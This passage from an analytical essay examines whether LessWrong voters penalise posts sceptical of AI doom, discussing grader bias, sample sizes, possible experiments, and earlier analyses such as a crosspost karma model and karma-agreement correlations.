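Botas asked readers whether it was reasonable, to some extent, to tune the graders to match karma. That may be fine for finding overlooked posts, but it would make a test for bias circular. Suppose two posts are equally good, but the concerned one gets 30 karma and the sceptical one gets 20 because voters penalise its stance. A grader tuned to match karma learns to give the sceptical post a lower quality grade. In a regression that controls for that grade, the 10-point penalty then shows up as an effect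 of quality instead of stance.

A grader can end up sharing the voters' prejudice without any formal training. If an analyst tries several sets of instructions and keeps the one whose grades match karma best, that choice favors a prejudiced grader over a fair one. Choosing the instructions using posts unrelated to AI would be safer. Graders should not see the karma or the author's name, for the same reasons that coders should not.

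An analyst could also test the grader by reversing the conclusions of some posts while keeping the evidence and reasoning as similar as possible. If the grades fall whenever the conclusion becomes sceptical, the grader is biased. People on both sides of the AI doom debate could grade a sample as a further check.

A noisy grader causes the opposite error. Suppose readers vote fairly, but sceptical posts are worse and earn 12 fewer points of karma as a result. If half of the variation in grades among posts on the same side is random noise, the regression removes only half of this difference, and the remaining 6 points look like a penalty for scepticism. Better grades would shrink that false penalty, so a useful check is whether the estimated bias falls as the grader improves.

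Retrospective votes are another measure of quality. In the EA Forum's Decade Review, users scored older posts from −9 to +9 by how valuable they had been. *Improving Karma* compares the top 150 posts in that vote with the top 371 by inflation-adjusted karma. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.47, but more than half of the Review's 150 posts were missing from the karma list.

The author gave every missing post a rank of 1,000, so the 0.47 depends partly on an arbitrary choice. It also covers only posts that did very well in the Review, so it is weak evidence about ordinary ones. Still, karma and the later vote clearly rank many posts differently, which is a reason not to treat either as the true measure of quality.

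LessWrong's retrospective reviews, such as the one covering 2022 posts, could also serve as a proxy for quality. A vote held years later avoids the rush of early voting and lets people consider how a forecast turned out. But many of the voters are the same people, and they may still dislike conclusions they disliked in 2022. People also tend to review posts they remember, which favours posts that already had high karma. Cross-posted articles' scores on the EA Forum are another possible proxy, though the two sites share many readers.

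### How many posts are enough?

Even with perfect controls, a small sample can't reveal a modest bias. Take 40 sceptical posts and 400 others, with a standard deviation of 50 points in each group. The standard error of the gap between their averages is

50 × √(1/40 + 1/400) ≈ 8.3 points

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 16 points. If the sceptical posts scored 10 points lower on average, the true gap could plausibly be anything from a 26-point penalty to a 6-point bonus. If the true penalty were 10 points, a study of this size would have less than a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant gap.

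Collecting more concerned posts would barely reduce the margin of error. Even with an unlimited number of them, it would still be 15.5 points, because there are only 40 sceptical posts. Reducing it to 5 points at the same ratio would take about 420 sceptical posts and 4,200 concerned ones.

Good controls can reduce the margin of error by explaining some of the variation in scores. If author, month, topic and quality accounted for half of the variance, the margin would fall from 16 points to about 11. But comparing posts by the same author uses fewer posts. If 28 of the 40 sceptical posts came from people who write only sceptical posts, those 28 would drop out. If the other 12 came from 12 different authors who had each also written ten concerned posts, the margin would be about 30 points, or 21 if the scores of each author's posts had a standard deviation of 35 instead of 50.

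These figures assume that every post is an independent piece of evidence. Forty posts by five prolific sceptics are weaker evidence than forty posts by forty people, since all five might be unpopular for reasons other than their scepticism. The analyst should therefore treat posts by the same author as related when calculating the margin of error. Mistakes in coding stance also shrink the measured gap, which makes it harder to detect.

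A result of "no significant difference" from a small sample is weak evidence that voting is fair. The margin of error is more informative because it shows how large a bias the data could have missed.

### Experiments and their limits

An experiment can avoid many of these problems by changing one thing at random. The easiest thing to change is whether readers see the author's name. Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues did this on a site similar to Reddit (*Identity effects in social media*, 2023). The experiment ran for 89 weeks and covered nearly 350,000 comments by 3,725 people, according to *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media* (Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit, 2024).

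Commenters with better reputations got more upvotes and fewer downvotes. Showing commenters' names accounted for 28% of reputation's link with upvotes and 61% of its link with downvotes. The rest remained when names were hidden, presumably because people with good reputations tend to write better comments. If LessWrong is similar, an established author's name does more to prevent downvotes than to attract upvotes, and unknown sceptics lack that protection.

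Chand and colleagues reran the analysis and got almost the same figures for reputation, 26% and 60%. They give the overall range as 15% to 60%, compared with 28% to 61% in the original, but the 15% is for replies. For votes alone, their range is 26% to 60%.

LessWrong already has most of what such an experiment would need. A commenter under *[Meta] anonymous merit or public status* mentions an optional mode that hides names and karma, and the same page suggests comparing authors' upvotes with and without their names shown. Readers who choose to hide names may be unusually keen to be fair, so the team would need to assign the mode at random, with users' consent. If hiding names shrank the gap in votes between sceptical and concerned posts, reputation would explain part of it. Any remaining gap could be due to quality or tone, as well as stance.

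The team could run a similar trial on early votes. *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* proposes hiding a comment's karma and agreement scores for the first hour. Hiding the scores on a random half of new posts would show whether sceptical posts score lower because later readers follow the first few voters.

To isolate the effect of stance, an experimenter would need posts that differ only in their conclusion, as in Mahoney's study of journal reviewers. The posts could report the same fictitious experiment with opposite results, each from a new account. This design comes closest to measuring stance bias as defined, but it would mean publishing false findings on a forum where people might act on them. Two nearly identical posts would also look suspicious, and moderators review newcomers' first posts before they appear.

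A recent experiment on Reddit shows how badly people can react to planted posts. Researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a community where users invite arguments against their own opinions, to try to change people's minds. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The researchers did not ask users for consent, and they admitted breaking the community's rule against AI-written comments.

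The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify this and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study impossible. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to block publication because it considered the risks minimal. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university later said the results would not be published, and Reddit was considering legal action.

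One critic worried that users of r/ChangeMyView would no longer trust that they were talking to people. LessWrong readers could similarly begin to suspect that any newcomer with an unpopular argument was part of a study, which would hurt the sceptics whose treatment the experiment was meant to investigate.

A moderator of r/ChangeMyView told Retraction Watch that the moderators were happy to help researchers who came to them first, but that manipulating users was different from observing them. Bohren and colleagues also created accounts under invented names, but they had approval from the ethics boards of two universities, and their questions were real mathematics. People who answered those questions lost little by not knowing who had asked them, but someone who spends an hour rebutting an insincere argument about human extinction has more reason to feel cheated.

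Using volunteers would avoid most of the deception. LessWrong users could agree to rate a set of posts on a separate page, knowing that the researchers had altered some of them but not which ones. Each person would see only one version of each post. People who know they are in a study may be more careful than usual, so the results could understate the bias in ordinary voting. The study would also leave out the effects of front-page ranking and other people's votes.

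A trial on the site could use genuine posts, so nobody would read anything the author didn't believe. Authors would volunteer two honest titles for a sceptical post, one that revealed its conclusion and one that only named the subject, and the site would show each reader one of them at random. Authors would do the same for posts that express concern about AI doom, in case readers dislike any title that announces a conclusion. Most readers would discover the stance once they opened the post, so the trial would mainly measure snap judgements, including those of people who vote without reading to the end.

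## What have existing analyses of the votes found?

Nobody appears to have published a study that relates karma on LessWrong to the stance of posts about AI risk. Some researchers have sorted posts by content without testing the votes. Others have analysed votes, but they didn't record what anyone argued. Their results show that karma can correlate strongly with a post's topic or with readers' agreement, so a test of stance bias would have to account for both.

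### Studies of content that leave out the votes

*From Paperclips to Bombs*, which sorted 884 LessWrong posts into abstract and tangible risk, came close to having the data needed to test for voting bias. The researchers first downloaded 901 posts and 12,768 comments, along with upvotes, numbers of comments and authors' karma. But they used the upvotes only to decide what to read. After a program divided the texts into 108 topics, the researchers chose two that seemed to change around the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They then picked ten posts and ten comments from those two topics, favouring the ones with the most upvotes.

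If readers do vote down sceptical posts, a sample of twenty popular texts will contain few of them. The researchers noticed that the discussions in both topics focused on the catastrophic risks of developing AI further. This could be because voters filtered out the doubters or because few people express doubts in posts tagged "ai-risk" and "alignment", and we can't tell which from this sample.

The study also describes karma as promoting careful contributions and norms such as interpreting opposing arguments charitably. Critics dispute roughly this claim, which the researchers took from an earlier writer and did not check against their data. Someone could still classify the 901 posts by stance and compare their scores. But the posts came from 454 authors, about two each, so very few authors would have written both a sceptical post and a concerned one.

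*AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)* also drew on posts from LessWrong and the EA Forum. It ranks the websites that writers link to when they discuss AI, with OpenAI's at the top, but this ranking does not measure votes. The analysis of EA Forum authors in which GPT-5.5 scored posts on an "AI doom axis" measured something like stance, but not on LessWrong.

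Research on Reddit is further ahead, though nobody seems to have run quite this test there either. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) covers 931,640 posts published in 25 communities between the release of ChatGPT and June 2026. The researchers read 20 posts from each of the more polarised communities and labelled the community pro-AI, anti-AI or mixed. These labels don't help measure how a community's members treat dissent, because a post defending AI in an anti-AI community gets the same label as every other post there.

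As a check, however, they tried selecting posts by keyword, which kept fewer than a third of the posts they had sampled by hand from the polarised communities. A LessWrong study that relied on phrases or tags could also miss many relevant posts, especially if sceptics are less likely to describe their subject as "AI risk".

Goyal and colleagues tested which wording earns high scores on Reddit. Posts framed as broad prompts for discussion had about 43% higher odds of a high score than narrow requests for help. Posts full of questions had about 30% lower odds, and posts with tentative language also did worse. Similar effects could confound analyses of LessWrong votes. A sceptic who responds to an argument for doom with a long list of questions might lose karma for the format rather than the scepticism. However, LessWrong readers who value expressions of uncertainty may respond better to tentative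 language than Reddit readers do.

### The same posts on two forums

The most relevant analysis of LessWrong scores is Kniejski's (2025) *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma*, which covers 189 posts published on both LessWrong and the EA Forum between 6 March and 29 September 2025. It uses each post's EA Forum karma as a proxy for quality to see which subjects did better or worse on LessWrong than their quality would suggest.

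Kniejski sorted the posts into six categories and estimated one number for each:

LessWrong karma = rate for the category × EA Forum karma

| Category | Posts | LessWrong points per 100 EA Forum points |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 161 |
| AI safety: risks, predictions and scenarios | 71 | 151 |
| AI safety: advice, hiring and other practical matters | 31 | 97 |
| AI safety: news and events | 32 | 81 |
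| Choosing between causes and doing the most good | 24 | 43 |
| Other causes, mostly animal welfare and biosecurity | 11 | 35 |

A post with 60 points on the EA Forum would therefore get about 91 on LessWrong if it described an AI catastrophe scenario, but only 21 if it was about farmed animals. This is roughly what one would expect of a forum with a special focus on AI, and Kniejski didn't find the results surprising either.

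The difference between 151 and 81 doesn't show that voters reward alarm, because the categories don't separate concerned posts from sceptical ones. The one for risks and scenarios took every AI safety post that was neither news nor practical, so it would also include a post arguing that AI will never kill anyone. Suppose all 71 posts had 100 points on the EA Forum. The rate would be 151 if each of them scored 151 on LessWrong, but also if 61 concerned posts averaged 160 and 10 sceptical ones averaged 96. Kniejski's figures would be the same in both cases, even though the concerned posts averaged 64 points more in the second.

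The topic rates are also unreliable. Kniejski calls the model very simple and mentions two of its main weaknesses, the influence of outliers and the lack of an intercept, which is a starting score that a post gets regardless of its quality. Without an intercept, the model assumes that a post with no karma on the EA Forum will have none on LessWrong. Kniejski thought this made the results easier to interpret, but admitted that there may always be "nice people who will just upvote everything".

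Such people could create differences between categories that don't exist. Suppose every post on LessWrong gets 20 points from them, plus half its EA Forum score. If the posts in one category all have 20 points on the EA Forum, they get 30 on LessWrong, and the model gives the category a rate of 150 per 100. If the posts in another category all have 100, they get 70, and the rate is 70 per 100. LessWrong readers scored both categories by the same rule, but the one that did worse on the EA Forum appears more than twice as popular. So if posts about AI scenarios tend to score lower on the EA Forum than posts about animal welfare, the missing intercept could explain part of the difference between 151 and 35.

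Outliers matter so much in a model of this kind because a post's influence on the rate grows with the square of its EA Forum score. Kniejski names one outlier, an announcement by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours of a video about the *AI 2027* scenario, which had 243 points on the EA Forum and 54 on LessWrong. Its EA Forum score gives it as much influence as 37 posts with 40 points each. Kniejski seems to have counted the announcement as news, a category with only 31 other posts. If each of those had scored 40 on both forums, the rate would have been 100 without the announcement and 58 with it.

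The same arithmetic gives unpopular posts, which critics of LessWrong care about most, almost no influence on the model. A post with 5 points on the EA Forum has 1/400 of the influence of one with 100, and a post with zero points has none.

The model accounts for 59.4% of the variation in LessWrong karma, but Kniejski warns that this figure doesn't mean much. The statistic normally shows how much better a model does than guessing the average score for every post. When a model has no intercept, the comparison is usually with guessing zero, which is much easier to beat. If scores averaged 50 points with a standard deviation of 50, guessing 50 for every post would "account for" half of the variation by that measure.

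Kniejski also chose the categories and sorted the posts alone, and thought there were other reasonable ways to do it. The productivity and rationality group, for example, mixed posts that seemed typical of LessWrong with posts that seemed typical of the EA Forum. That group had only 20 posts, so moving a few popular ones to another group could change its place at the top of the table.

### EA Forum karma as a measure of quality

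The model also assumes that EA Forum readers can recognise a good post. *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma?* examines how closely karma tracks the good a post does, and whether a post with twice the karma is about twice as valuable. Its first attempt at an answer relies on one researcher's analysis of ten posts that had won the forum's prize. The sample is very small and includes only prizewinners, so it can't show whether karma separates good posts from bad ones.

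A LessWrong user calculated a comparable figure for the site from the results of one of its retrospective reviews. The correlation between posts' karma and their vote totals in the review was 0.355, or 0.425 without one outlier, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Squaring these numbers gives the share of the variation in review votes that is associated with karma, which is 13% or 18%.

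The same user said voters had marked the outlier down heavily because of who wrote it. If so, even a vote meant to identify the best posts partly reflected feelings about an author. Another user thought karma tracked the review votes fairly well up to about 150 points and much less clearly above that, and saw weak evidence of herding.

A proxy for post quality that shares the bias of LessWrong votes is a more serious problem than one that is only noisy. If the same people vote down a sceptical post on both sites, its low EA Forum score will make it look like a bad post that deserved its low score on LessWrong.

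### Adding stance to the design

Someone could extend Kniejski's analysis by labelling each AI post's stance and checking whether sceptical posts do worse on LessWrong than their EA Forum scores predict. This would avoid having to judge whether sceptical and concerned posts are equally good, because both forums get the same text by the same author at about the same time.

What it would measure is a difference between the forums. Suppose that a post deserves the same score, q, on both sites, and that readers take b(LW) points off sceptical posts on LessWrong and b(EA) points off them on the EA Forum. For a sceptical post,

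EA Forum score − LessWrong score = (q − b(EA)) − (q − b(LW)) = b(LW) − b(EA)

For a concerned post the difference is zero.

| Penalty on LessWrong | Penalty on the EA Forum | Apparent penalty on LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 15 | −5 |

LessWrong readers take off 10 points in every row, but the analyst would find the full penalty only if the EA Forum had no bias. In the last row, LessWrong would seem to favour sceptics. This is plausible because Yarrow Bouchard complained about downvotes on the EA Forum for doubting that AGI is near, and the user who replied suspected that LessWrong might be better.

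A finding of no difference would therefore not rule out bias on LessWrong. A large penalty on LessWrong would be more informative, because it would show that its readers were harsher on sceptical posts than another audience with many of the same members. But the EA Forum's readers might have been too generous to those posts. Authors may also be better known on one site than the other, which an analyst could allow for by comparing an author's sceptical posts with the same author's other cross-posts, where there are enough of them.

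Authors also choose which posts to publish on both sites. Someone who expects a hostile reception on LessWrong can publish only on the EA Forum. The sceptical posts on both sites would then be the ones whose authors expected LessWrong readers to like them, and the measured penalty would be too small.

Kniejski's sample is much too small to test for a penalty on sceptical posts. It has 134 posts about AI safety, and if a tenth of them were sceptical, the analyst would be comparing 13 posts with 121. If the difference between a post's two scores had a standard deviation of 40 points, the 95% margin of error would be about 23 points, and the analyst would probably miss a 10-point penalty. Kniejski could have downloaded more posts but stopped because the first results weren't interesting. Going back several years would help, provided the analyst allowed for the growth in scores on each site.

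### Karma and agreement

Readers can give a comment karma and vote separately on whether they agree with it, so the two scores can be compared. An EA Forum user compared them in the year that forum introduced agreement votes and reported a "strong relationship between overall karma and agreement". The user warned that the sample wasn't huge because the votes were so new.

A correlation between karma and agreement fits the complaint that people upvote what they agree with. Readers may be biased, and rate comments they agree with as better contributions than they really are. But one commenter pointed out that the correlation could also arise without bias. People tend to agree with what is true, and true comments tend to be more useful, so karma and agreement would rise together even if every reader voted on usefulness alone.

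Here is an example of the second reading, with invented numbers. Suppose half of all comments are true, and that 70% of true comments are useful but only 30% of false ones. Readers agree with 80% of the true comments and 20% of the false ones. Then 80% of the comments they agree with are true, so 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of those comments are useful. Among the comments they disagree with, 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38% are useful. So comments that readers agree with would get more karma on average even if readers voted only on usefulness.

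But this explanation only works if readers can tell what is true. If they agreed with half of the true comments and half of the false ones, 50% of the comments they agreed with would be useful, and so would 50% of the rest, so the innocent correlation would disappear. The second reading is therefore most convincing on questions with checkable answers, such as what a term in machine learning means, and much less convincing on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. A strong link between agreement and karma would look more like bias in comments about AI doom than in comments about programming.

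The commenter who set out the two readings suspected that voting on the EA Forum was closer to the virtuous one. Someone else noticed that the comments with the highest agreement scores were all defences against criticism, mostly of the movement's leaders or their actions. Those scores may reflect loyalty, or they may be high because arguments about leaders attract many voters. A few top comments are also weak evidence of how people vote on the rest.

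Another user suggested that audience size could also explain much of the overall correlation. Suppose every comment gets three upvotes for each downvote, and two agree votes for each disagree vote. A comment with 12 karma votes and 12 agreement votes has 6 karma and an agreement score of 4. A comment with 120 of each has 60 karma and an agreement score of 40. Both scores are higher for the second comment, although readers liked the two comments equally. The commenter who had proposed the first two explanations replied that this third one could probably be broken down into them, but in this example the scores rise together without either. Dividing each score by its number of votes would remove most of the effect.

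Vote weights could also produce a correlation, since one established user who casts strong votes on both scales can move both scores by several points. So could the visible scores, which readers normally see before they read a comment. A commenter on *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* offered to opt in to a feature that would show a few random comments at the top of the page with their scores hidden. If karma and agreement matched less closely in votes on those comments, the visible scores would explain some of the correlation.

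A survey of Reddit users in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) supports the first reading more directly, because it asked people about both opinions they shared and opinions they didn't. Participants said they were likely to upvote 83.0% of the viewpoints they agreed with and 65.4% of those they disagreed with. They were predicting their own votes, though, and may have made themselves sound fairer than they are.

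If voters behaved as they said, even this moderate preference would put sceptical comments at a disadvantage on a forum where a large majority worried about AI doom. If four fifths of readers were worried, a concerned comment would appeal to 79% of all readers and a sceptical one to 69%.

The survey also looked at whether inclusion, diversity and moderation in a community affected the gap, and found no sign that they did for upvoting. That is a little discouraging for LessWrong's moderators, who try to be lenient towards criticism of AI risk, though a survey of Reddit can't show what their leniency achieves.

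Nobody seems to have published a correlation between karma and agreement for LessWrong. One user wrote that the two are usually strongly correlated even though people vote on them separately, but gave no number. Another suggested using the query interface to compare LessWrong with the EA Forum. To calculate the correlation from *lesswrong_260509*, the public dataset from May 2026, an analyst would have to add agreement votes and subtract authors' automatic votes from karma, since the agreement score has no equivalent.

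### Comments that readers liked but disagreed with

A comment with high karma and a very negative agreement score is useful evidence because agreement can't easily explain its karma. One user asked for a way to search for such comments, arguing that their karma "has been deconfounded". The user thought people had probably upvoted them because the arguments changed their minds a little or deserved more attention. If readers rewarded only agreement, such comments would be rare, but the EA Forum user who defended LessWrong believed they were fairly common there.

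But a comment can get these scores without anyone upvoting something they disagree with. If it has 30 karma and an agreement score of −20, for example, thirty sceptics may have upvoted it without voting on agreement, while twenty worried readers clicked "disagree" without voting on karma. LessWrong's staff could check how many of the people who clicked "disagree" also upvoted the comment, but the public totals don't show this.

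Readers may also have disagreed with only part of a comment. One LessWrong commenter called an upvote combined with a disagree vote "a natural situation", because a comment can make several claims, and one obviously wrong claim doesn't spoil the others. The commenter thought a downvote combined with an agree vote suited remarks that are true but trivial, irrelevant or unkind. A sceptical comment could therefore earn high karma for summarising somebody's argument helpfully, even if readers rejected the comment's own conclusion.

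The quality of these comments could help show which of the two readings is right. Suppose two comments have 30 karma each, but one has an agreement score of +20 and the other −20. If readers give less karma to comments they disagree with, the second comment should be better on average, because it earned the same karma despite the disagreement. If readers vote on usefulness alone, the two should be about equally good. An analyst could test this by having people from both sides of the debate grade many such pairs without seeing the scores.

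Labelling each comment as sceptical or concerned about AI doom would make this analysis a more direct test of the complaint about LessWrong. Suppose that among comments with agreement scores between −10 and −20, the sceptical and concerned ones both average 12 karma. That would suggest that readers treat comments they disagree with alike, and that sceptics lose karma mainly because readers disagree with more of their comments. If the sceptical comments averaged 4 karma and the concerned ones 12, something besides disagreement would be lowering the sceptics' karma, whether their stance, rudeness or weaker arguments.
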